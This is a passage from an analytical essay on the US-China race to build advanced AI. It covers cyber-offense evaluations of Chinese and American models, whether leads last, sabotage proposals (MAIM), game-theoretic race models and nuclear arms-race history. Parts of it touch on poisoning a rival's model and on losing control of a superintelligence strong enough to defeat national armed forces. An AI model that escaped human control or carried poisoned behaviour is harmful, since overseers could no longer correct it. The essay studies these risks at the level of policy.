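The gap is clearest in offensive cyber work, which matters most for military purposes. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, it got through 17 of the 32 steps on the simulated network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives overall scores on the same test of 32.2% for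 Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the top American models.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a contrasting result from a trial by the Israeli firm A Security. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at finding flaws planted in web applications. The firm tested no Anthropic model, and it ran the models inside its own four-agent system, which may have narrowed the differences between them. The result still suggests that a Chinese model can be good enough for some attacks while trailing well behind on harder ones.

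All these comparisons cover only models that evaluators can access. In CAISI's July assessment, Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, scored 57% on the Chrome test, while the best public American model scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. The American lead may therefore be longer when measured by the models its government could use than by public ones, though Chinese developers may also be holding models back.

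### How long do leads last?

A company rarely leads in AI for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Rankings just below the top also change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

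The national lead has been much steadier. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. If the lag stays about the same for years, the follower must be improving about as fast as the leader.

Distillation helps a follower keep up once customers can query a new model. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of targeted distillation of advanced American models, according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, Tom's Hardware reports. A follower cannot start distilling a model until it has access to it, so keeping a model private protects the lead. Distillation alone is unlikely to take a follower past the model it copies.

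A spy who copied the weights of an unreleased American model could erase the American lead in that generation of models overnight. China would still need chips to run millions of copies, and it would not automatically know how to build the next model. Research papers and open weights shorten a lead more slowly, by saving rivals from repeating experiments that others have already run. Chinese laboratories publish a great deal, so American laboratories benefit too.

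Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that China's other supposed strengths, in talent, electricity and data, will close the gap. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks. It may have more raw data from surveillance, but recent gains in AI come increasingly from the later stages of training, which need specialised data.

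Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that builds better ones, could make the same lead in time a much larger lead in ability. Suppose two laboratories follow the same path six months apart, and at a certain level of ability their AI does enough research to make progress five times as fast. In the six months after the leader reaches that level, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. The follower then reaches the same level and speeds up too. The lead is still six months, but the gap in ability is five times as large. If a shortage of chips kept the follower from speeding up as much, the lead would grow in months as well.

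Aschenbrenner reasoned that AI would speed up AI research, which is the best argument that a short lead could become decisive. Nobody knows whether research would become five times as fast or closer to one and a half times. The Decoder notes that Chinese developers, like OpenAI and Anthropic, say their own models already accelerate their research, so the United States might not be the only country to benefit. Faster research also would not speed up shipbuilding by the same amount.

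### Sabotage instead of racing

A follower that cannot catch up can try to stop the leader. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that any major power would try to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into lasting dominance, first by threatening to sabotage the rival's project and then, if necessary, by doing so. It calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

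A state could have two reasons to sabotage a rival's AI development. The rival might use superintelligence to dominate that state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. The second reason would apply even if the rival had no wish to dominate anyone.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of escalation that includes cyberattacks and model poisoning, in which a saboteur corrupts a model, for instance through its training data. At the extreme, a state destroys data centres or the chip supply chain. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, also mentions physical strikes on the energy infrastructure that AI training needs. Ideally, governments see the danger and avoid provocative projects, so nobody escalates.

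For that to happen, the saboteur must be able to see the project, both sides must know what would trigger an attack, and the attack must work. Critics doubt all three conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are serving customers or training a superintelligence, and a better algorithm may leave no outward sign. If self-improvement took only a few months, intelligence reports that arrived a few months late would be useless. A false alarm could lead a state to bomb a data centre that was only running chatbots.

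Clear red lines are also hard to draw. A nuclear test is an obvious event, but AI takes over research gradually. A ban on "fully automated AI research" would have to define how much human supervision makes research less than fully automated. A company could automate much of its research without its rivals, or even its own managers, agreeing that it had crossed the line.

The most serious objection is that sabotage may not be feasible. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither country can carry it out without nuclear weapons. Wildeford was also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Covert sabotage might only delay the leader. If the delay is two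 months, a follower that was six months behind is still four months behind, and the leader now knows to look for intruders. Missiles would cause a longer delay but would also start a war with a nuclear power.

The comparison with mutual assured destruction fails here because MAIM requires a state to strike first, in peacetime and on uncertain evidence, and then hope that the other side accepts the damage. A nuclear deterrent threatens retaliation, so nobody has to strike first as long as it works.

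Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They think capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and say stabilising measures could turn this impulse into a deterrent. The measures in the original paper include spelling out the escalation ladder, placing data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

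This is a good answer to anyone who objects only that a world of mutual sabotage is unattractive, since such a world may come about whether or not anyone wants it. It is a weaker answer to the objection that sabotage would fail, because better communication cannot give a state weapons it lacks. Defenders could add that a threat can deter without being certain to succeed. Even a 20% chance of losing a $50 billion data centre might make a company hesitate to build it. But governments that believe superintelligence will decide who rules the world would probably accept much worse odds. The critics may well be right that sabotage would be an unreliable deterrent, but a frightened government might still try it.

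### When would a rival attack?

A follower's choice can be put in a simple form. Let p be the chance, in the follower's eyes, that the leader will gain a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, and s the chance that sabotage would prevent it. L is the loss the follower would suffer under the leader's domination, and C is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile when

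p × s × L > C

As the leader pulls ahead, p rises. But s falls, because a leader with far better AI can protect its laboratories and block attacks. The figures below are only illustrative.

| Stage | p | s | p × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Nearly decisive lead | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Decisive lead | 95% | 5% | About 5% |

If an attack would harm the follower a tenth as much as domination would, attacking is worthwhile only when p × s is above 10%. The follower then holds back while the lead is small, because it can still hope to catch up, and once the lead is decisive, because an attack would almost certainly fail. The danger is greatest in between, when the follower thinks it is about to lose its last chance to stop the leader. A more convincing case that the winner will dominate everyone therefore gives the loser a stronger reason to attack first, which is one good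 reason to agree with *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is self-defeating.

At today's lead of four to eight months, Beijing can keep trying to catch up, which is easier than sabotage. The danger of sabotage would grow if the entente strategy worked and the lead widened. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, Beijing responds to the widening lead by cooperating. It might do so if it believed that the lead was useful but not decisive. Chinese leaders would have to judge this without knowing how capable the unreleased American models were, and they would act on their judgement even if it was wrong.

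The coalition could make an attack less tempting by reducing what China stands to lose. Amodei's later offer to share the scientific and medical benefits with China would help, but a state with a decisive advantage could break its promises, so Beijing would have reason to discount them. The coalition could also stop short of a lead that looks decisive. To do that, it would need to know how large a lead is enough, and Qian found nobody in Washington with a clear answer. The implicit answer seemed to be that a larger lead is always better.

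## How can one side's bid for a lead make the other run faster?

A government that fears a rival's lead will usually spend more on catching up long before it considers sabotage, even when neither side wants a war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the best-known account of why this happens, argues that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and that those states respond because no world government will protect them. Householders can bar their windows without threatening their neighbors, but before the First World War, a British navy strong enough to protect the country's shipping could also raid foreign coasts and cut off foreign colonies. The British thought of their fleet as defensive, while the Germans saw that it threatened their trade.

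### Two ways to misjudge a rival

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two models of how such conflicts escalate. In the spiral model, both states want only security, but each takes the other's build-up as a sign of aggression and responds with its own. In the deterrence model, one state wants to expand and treats restraint as weakness. The models imply opposite policies. Reassurance can end a spiral, but it encourages a state that wants to expand. A build-up can stop such a state, but it worsens a spiral.

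A government sure of its own good intentions has trouble seeing a spiral. Jervis quotes the US Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told the Senate in 1949 that NATO was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that complained should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was evidence of Soviet guilt. The opposite mistake can be worse. British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and their attempts to satisfy him helped bring on the war they feared.

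Tegmark's prediction that China will race if America does is close to the spiral model. Amodei's belief that authoritarian countries would keep going whatever the democracies did is closer to the deterrence model. Chinese spending on AI could rise in much the same way under either model, so an increase does not show who is right. China might also fit both models, since its leaders could both fear American domination and want Taiwan.

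Two states can spiral into an arms race without either making a mistake. Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats the security dilemma as the rational basis for the spiral model, because states that want only security can still end up competing. In later work he distinguished arms races in which building up is each side's best option from those in which a state arms even though restraint would have left it safer. Whether a state should arm depends on how strong it is compared with its rival, how easy attack is compared with defence, and what it knows about its rival's motives. The state also has to account for its rival's response. If a policy gives the United States 12 more months of lead over China, and China's extra effort wins back 9 of them, the net gain is 3 months, and China is more frightened than before. Advocates of chip controls can argue that their policy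 would preserve more of the lead, because a country short of chips cannot respond in full.

### Can a rival tell defence from attack?

Jervis identified two conditions that affect how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. When defence is cheaper, a state can respond to a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next response is smaller still, and the build-ups taper off. When attack is cheaper, each side has to respond quickly and in full, and may be tempted to strike first. The second is whether states can distinguish defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, a state can fortify itself without frightening its neighbours.

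AI does badly on the second condition, because a model like Mythos can serve both defenders and attackers, and satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing. The evidence on the first condition is mixed. The early access that helped the makers of Firefox would also have helped an attacker, so the advantage may go to whichever side is ahead. That would make a lead more valuable to the country that has it and more alarming to its rival.

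When defence has the advantage, two states can both feel secure with roughly equal forces. Seeking a lead also removes this, one of the usual ways to avoid an arms race, because only one state can lead. Jervis warned that a state made invulnerable by being stronger than most others can exploit them from that position, so they will grow apprehensive and arm. The entente strategy comes close to what he described because it aims for military superiority.

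He thought the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before it responds, while one that a single surprise could destroy has to assume the worst. This is a point in favour of RAND's proposal to make the United States resilient whatever course AI takes, since a country can harden its own networks without being ahead of anyone. Claims of a decisive advantage also do some of their harm before any country has one, because they give rivals reason to assume the worst.

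### What happens if each side reacts to the other?

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson turned this kind of reaction into a pair of equations in the 1930s. Let x and y be the two sides' levels of arms, or here the resources they devote to AI. In the symmetric case:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The left-hand side is how fast each side's level is changing. The constant k measures how strongly a side reacts to the other's level, a measures how much the cost of its own effort holds it back, and g is the push that would exist even without a rival. Richardson thought of g mainly as grievance and ambition, but in AI it would also include profit.

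If k is less than a, both sides settle at g / (a − k). With a = 1 and g = 1, each side settles at 2 when k = 0.5 and at 5 when k = 0.8, so a moderately stronger reaction can produce a much larger build-up. If k is 1 or more, the build-up has no ceiling, because each increase provokes a response too large for costs to offset.

Suppose the United States decides to scale faster, which raises its g in the equations from 1 to 2, while China's ambitions stay the same. If k is zero, Chinese effort does not change. With k = 0.5, American effort rises from 2 to about 3.3 and Chinese effort from 2 to about 2.7. With k = 0.8, Chinese effort rises from 5 to about 7.2.

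Chip controls, by contrast, make effort more expensive for China. Doubling China's a, with k back at 0.5, lowers Chinese effort from 2 to about 0.9 and American effort to about 1.4, since the US has less to react to. But controls could also make China react more strongly. If China's k tripled to 1.5, its effort would return to 2, and the controls would not have reduced it at all. So the two halves of the entente strategy may have opposite effects. Scaling quickly tends to speed up the other side, while denying it chips tends to slow it down unless the controls make it react much more strongly.

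The states in Richardson's model respond mechanically and never look ahead, so neither can slow down in the hope that the other will follow. The model's constants never change, although an election or a crisis could change all of them. It also omits quality, secrecy and safety, and it has no ceiling, although China's supply of chips could impose one. Jervis thought that the model fits the years before 1914 well, when governments expected short wars that favoured the attacker and their budgets reacted sharply to one another. But the model is hard to test, because two budgets that rise together for separate reasons can look just like they are reacting to each other.

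Much of the disagreement over the entente strategy can be expressed as a disagreement about the size of k. If China would do the same whatever America did, k is close to zero, so American restraint would not slow China's effort and the strategy would not accelerate it. If k is large, American restraint could slow China's effort and American scaling would speed it up. Advocates sometimes say that restraint would have no effect on Beijing while also warning that American complacency would encourage it. Holding both views consistently takes some care.

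### Larger leads and greater enmity

Competitors may also respond to each other by cutting back on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

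A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D, where s is the leader's level. Winning that way is worth at most s − D to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which holds when s is at most D/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1.

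| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

Increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 halves the chance of disaster, as Anthropic would expect. But if the effort to gain that lead also doubles enmity, disaster becomes more likely than it was at the start, as Tegmark would expect. Safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity, so a lead that grows by half improves safety only if enmity grows by less than half.

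Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's matters in this calculation, because the follower decides whether to overtake. On that reading, the danger comes less from how much Washington fears a Chinese victory than from how much Beijing fears an American one. Amodei's 2025 statement that China should share in the scientific and medical benefits would lower that fear if Beijing believed it. His 2024 language about isolating adversaries until they gave up competing would raise Beijing's fear.

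The model's most surprising result is that more information can raise the chance of disaster. Suppose two teams have the highest enmity, and capability varies over a range twice as wide as the range of safety. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know both. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take risks, while a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its safety margin. When capability matters little and enmity is low, however, public information can be safer than private. Published comparisons of American and Chinese models may do some harm by showing each side how close the other is. But secrecy makes trust harder, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that it could hinder an agreement.

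Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too. In the same example with public information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. An American coalition of several rival companies counts as more than one team here.

The model is as narrow as Richardson's, though in different ways. Capability is fixed from the start, so nobody can invest to get ahead. The race happens once, and the loser never builds a second AI. The numbers are not forecasts, but the ratio of lead to enmity seems useful for thinking about the strategy.

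### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a coordination game, which Jervis calls a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, works out which of these games two countries would be playing.

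Each country chooses normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets a smaller payoff, B. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected cost c from catastrophic risks. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of coming first, but a cautious country facing an accelerating one has only a chance x, which is less than a half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

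(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game if c is larger. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, the left-hand side is 2.4. A country facing a cautious rival would accelerate if the shared cost were 1, but not if it were 4.

Advocates can still make their main reply, which is that restraint by one side does not bind the other. In the RAND model, once a rival accelerates, a country bears the cost c whatever it does, so accelerating is always its best response, however high c is. This result depends on the assumption that two racing countries are no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. Without that assumption, a country in the example above should stay out of the race whenever joining would add more than 2.4 to its expected loss. The reply is therefore sound if the Chinese programme is dangerous enough by itself, but weak if much of the danger comes from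 two programmes hurrying each other.

The closer both governments think they are to AGI, the harder it is for them to hold back. Abraham and colleagues extended their model to many rounds, in which countries also earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. Suppose c is 1, so that the temptation to accelerate exceeds the cost by 1.4, and each country sticks to one policy throughout. If there is a 10% chance of AGI in each round, caution is the better policy if it earns at least 0.16 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, the required margin is 1.4, nine times as much. Threatening to retaliate against a country that cheats makes it easier to hold back, provided that the other side would detect the cheating.

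*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that build up over time to a game model of the race and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### When does a leader's pause tempt the follower?

The RAND model treats the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reintroduces a lead for one side. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until there is agreement that it is safe.

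In the model, each state either races or pauses. Racing makes a state faster but carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, and pausing removes that risk. A safe win is worth 1. The loss from a catastrophe, C, can exceed 1 because extinction would be a larger loss than victory would be a gain. The table puts numbers into the model's formulas for a winner-take-all race in which ability largely decides who wins.

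| Lead | Leader's chance of winning if both act alike | Leader pauses even if the follower races when C is above | Follower pauses in response to a pause when C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 1.4 | 3.6 |

A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. Suppose both think catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning is good, so that C is 2. With no lead, both prefer to pause together, but either will race if it suspects the other is racing. With a lead of 0.1, the follower races whatever the leader does, and the leader races in response. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses and the follower races, which raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

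Roussel and colleagues call the last case, which advocates of a lead warn about, "Subversion". Its chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% when both sides race. This gives some support to Anthropic's view that a comfortable lead is safer than a narrow one. With no lead, the risk could be zero, but only if the two sides trusted each other; otherwise it would be 15%. Increasing the lead from zero to 0.1 would make things worse by removing the chance of a joint pause.

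If coming second were worth 0.4 instead of nothing, the follower in the last case would pause too. A credible promise to share the benefits would therefore help in this model for much the same reason as in the 2013 one.

The word "pause" is a little misleading, because in the formulas two states that pause are still racing, only slowly and carefully, and one of them eventually wins with a safe superintelligence. A moratorium that nobody wins would have different payoffs, so the results may not apply to it.

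### A race with no winner

Tegmark would reject the idea that winning a race to AGI benefits the winner. In *The Hopium Wars* he contrasted his "suicide race" with an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. His argument depends on the prediction that someone will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He thinks companies have mostly taught their models to avoid saying harmful things, which falls far short of ensuring that a much more capable system has the right goals.

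The usual reply is that if America stopped, China could still develop superintelligence. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes Aschenbrenner, who called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". Roussel and colleagues quote a similar objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which said that a one-sided halt would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plans for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

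If Tegmark is right about control, though, building AGI first does not help. A Chinese AGI that nobody can control would be a disaster, and so would an American one built a year earlier. His premise gives America a reason to stop China from building AGI but no reason to build its own. It even gives some support to chip controls.

Tegmark's proposed national safety standards would allow "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that do particular jobs. They would ban potentially uncontrollable AGI until developers could give quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. Countries already keep unsafe drugs off their own markets whatever their rivals do. Once the United States and China both had these AI standards, they could press other countries to adopt them.

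This answers the point about restraint well if both governments share Tegmark's estimate of the danger. If Beijing saw only a 5% chance of losing control, it might treat an American ban as an opportunity. The advocates would then be right about Beijing's behaviour even if Tegmark were right about the technology. If careful developers can probably keep control, as Amodei thinks, it matters a great deal who builds AGI first.

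### What if the advocates' own assumptions make racing dangerous?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant what they take to be the assumptions behind a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and want above all to survive. They argue that these assumptions make racing a bad idea. Their argument doesn't require an estimate of how hard control is.

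A country that races would have to get past three dangers in turn. Its rivals might go to war to stop it. It might lose control of a system that, by assumption, can defeat the armed forces of a great power. And the few people who controlled the system could overthrow their own country's democracy. Even if the country had an 80% chance of getting past each danger, it would have only about a 50% chance of getting past all three.

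Superintelligence would probably be decisive only if progress near that level were very fast, because otherwise rivals would catch up before the leader's advantage became overwhelming. But very fast progress also leaves the least time to develop methods of control. Someone who expects a winner-takes-all race should therefore worry more about losing control than someone who expects slow progress.

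They find a similar dilemma in espionage. An American project will help China keep up if China can steal the results, and give China more reason to attack if it can't. Secrecy won't solve this, since a project of that size would be very hard to hide. China might hold off on attacking if it thought it had a good chance of winning the race, but then the race would be close and America would have no time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their work, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

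Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If q is the chance that the other side will hold back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is therefore better whenever q is above about 11%. They infer that verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

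That conclusion depends heavily on the value assigned to holding back alone. If that outcome were worth −50 instead of 0, a country would need to be about 86% sure that its rival would hold back too. Advocates think that being defenceless against a Chinese superintelligence would be a catastrophe on that scale. Katzke and Futerman can answer that a race is nearly as bad, since it could end in war or extinction. So the disagreement is about how much worse it is to be the only country that stopped than to be in a race.

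They also give a case in which racing is the rational choice. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about survival will build. This is the simplest form of the advocates' reply, and it is valid, but it assumes that the chance of China going ahead is fixed. Changing that chance is one of the main purposes of diplomacy and of the entente strategy itself. If an agreement, inspections or tighter chip controls brought it below 10%, the same government would choose to stop.

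The critique is narrower than its title suggests. Katzke and Futerman say that seeking a general technological advantage does not require a race to superintelligence. Their argument applies to Amodei's call for robust military superiority, which they quote, but largely not to a policy that kept America several months ahead in ordinary AI products.

### Does a close contest favour a truce?

After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, a Lawfare commentary that the Institute for Law and AI republished. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner half a mile from the finish might sensibly race an opponent who is still ten miles from it, but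 if both runners are at the starting line, they should agree to cancel the race.

If winning is worth 1, a truce 0 and losing −3, racing has a higher expected value than a truce only for a country with more than a 75% chance of winning. In a close contest neither country's chances are that high, so both should prefer the truce.

Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI might have momentum, meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last. They concede that racing harder would then make sense for a country already well ahead. But two nearly level countries gain the least from each extra step, and each can cancel the other's investment by matching it.

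Their argument is compatible with the 2013 model, even though that model treats a close contest as the most dangerous kind. A close race is when a truce would be most valuable, but also when a broken truce would do the most harm. A runner who stopped while the other kept going would be shot. The footrace leaves this problem out by letting the runners cancel the race together, whereas governments would have to stop while watching each other for signs of cheating.

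Goldstein and Salib propose a joint US-China laboratory at the frontier, with shared profits and equal control, so that both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time. They recognise that each would still worry about the other racing in secret, and suggest mutual transparency about the best models. Advocates of a lead could fairly object that this gives away too much at the start. If the laboratory collapsed after two years, China would keep what it had learned and America could not get its lead back. A limited agreement that either side could leave without losing much, such as a short pause in the largest training runs, would be easier to defend.

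It is also unclear which runner the United States resembles. Its lead of four to eight months puts it past the starting line but well short of nine and a half miles. An American government that expected controls and self-improving AI to widen that lead would want to wait before agreeing to a truce.

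## What does the nuclear arms race show?

The United States once had the kind of lead that the entente strategy aims for. It had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and stayed well ahead of the Soviet Union in strategic weapons (those that can reach the other country) until the late 1960s. Historians can now compare what each government believed with what its rival was doing, but they still disagree about how far each side was reacting to the other, since both had reasons of their own to build weapons.

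### The Manhattan Project

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee scientists in Britain and America soon feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. The fear was reasonable because Germany had excellent physicists, and its conquests gave it uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a Norwegian factory that made heavy water, a material used in reactors. In 1942 the United States began the Manhattan Project to build a bomb before Germany could.

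In 1942, the German army decided that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of nuclear research. American investigators learned how far behind the Germans were from papers they found in Strasbourg in November 1944, but work on the American bomb continued. Only one of the project's scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because the German threat had gone. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test.

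By then the United States had other reasons to finish. It had spent nearly $2 billion, it was still at war with Japan, and some officials thought the bomb would strengthen their position with Moscow. Without the fear of Germany, the Americans would probably have started later and spent less, and might not have had a bomb until well after the war. But once they were close, they kept going without a German rival. An AI race that began from fear of China could likewise continue after China had fallen far behind.

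Germany had little idea that the Manhattan Project existed and did not respond to it, but the Soviet Union did. Soviet spies had obtained intelligence about German research, as well as the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee found that a bomb was feasible. According to a New York Review of Books discussion of the historian David Holloway's account, this led Stalin to resume nuclear research in 1942, while German armies were advancing into his country. The British and American effort was aimed at Germany, but it set off a programme in an allied country.

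### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Stalin's atomic bomb programme stayed small until the Americans bombed Hiroshima. Two weeks later, he ordered a crash effort. The first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, four years and nine days after his order, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. This is the clearest case in the period of one side speeding up because of what the other had done, though the Soviet Union would almost certainly have built a bomb eventually.

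The Americans expected the Soviets to take much longer to build a bomb than they did. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, thought they might need 20 years, partly because he believed they lacked uranium. During the war, the United States and Britain had set up a trust to buy most of the world's known high-grade ore. The shortage slowed the Soviet programme at first, but Soviet engineers then found ore in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. They also copied the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which spies had given them. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

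The American nuclear monopoly gave Washington little power to coerce Stalin. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Stalin blockaded West Berlin. He did pull his troops out of northern Iran in 1946 under American pressure, but Iran had also promised him an oil concession. Stalin may have been bold partly because the United States had only about 9 bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, while the Soviet army was large enough to overrun much of Western Europe. The bomb may have deterred an invasion there, though nobody knows whether Stalin wanted one.

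In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for nuclear control to the United Nations. An international authority would own the uranium mines and run all dangerous nuclear plants, and countries would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Soviet diplomats replied that countries should ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the controls afterwards.

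Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have had to admit inspectors and stop their own work while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed with no way to detect Soviet cheating. Stalin had ordered his crash programme ten months before these proposals, and he probably would not have given it up on any terms that Washington could accept, so a more generous American offer might have failed too.

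The Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union a share of the benefits in return for giving up the contest, much as the entente strategy would offer China. Stalin refused, even though the United States had a complete monopoly on nuclear weapons. Atoms for Peace, the precedent Amodei cites, came four years after that monopoly ended, and the Soviet Union became a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of it.

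### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, American officials had to decide whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which uses a fission bomb to set off a much larger fusion explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American programme, warned in a memorandum that one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The State Department published the memorandum in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

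The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice on the hydrogen bomb. The committee gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years, but all eight members who signed its opinions opposed an all-out effort to develop it. Six of them wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build it. They argued that a bomb with no upper limit on its power could become a weapon of genocide, and they doubted that the Soviets would have one within a decade. Even if the Soviets did, the six argued, an American programme would not deter them, and the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs.

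The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the promise to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting every country to join a pledge. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because no country could perfect the weapon without testing it and others would probably detect the test. If the Soviets cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

In the same report, the committee called for more effort on battlefield atomic weapons and said it was not satisfied with the scale of bomb-material production, so it was not asking for restraint in general. If President Truman had taken its advice, the Soviet Union would still have faced a fast-growing American arsenal.

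Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort. According to Physics Today, advocates of the bomb had won by arguing that the Soviets, who had tested an atomic bomb much earlier than expected, might well be ahead.

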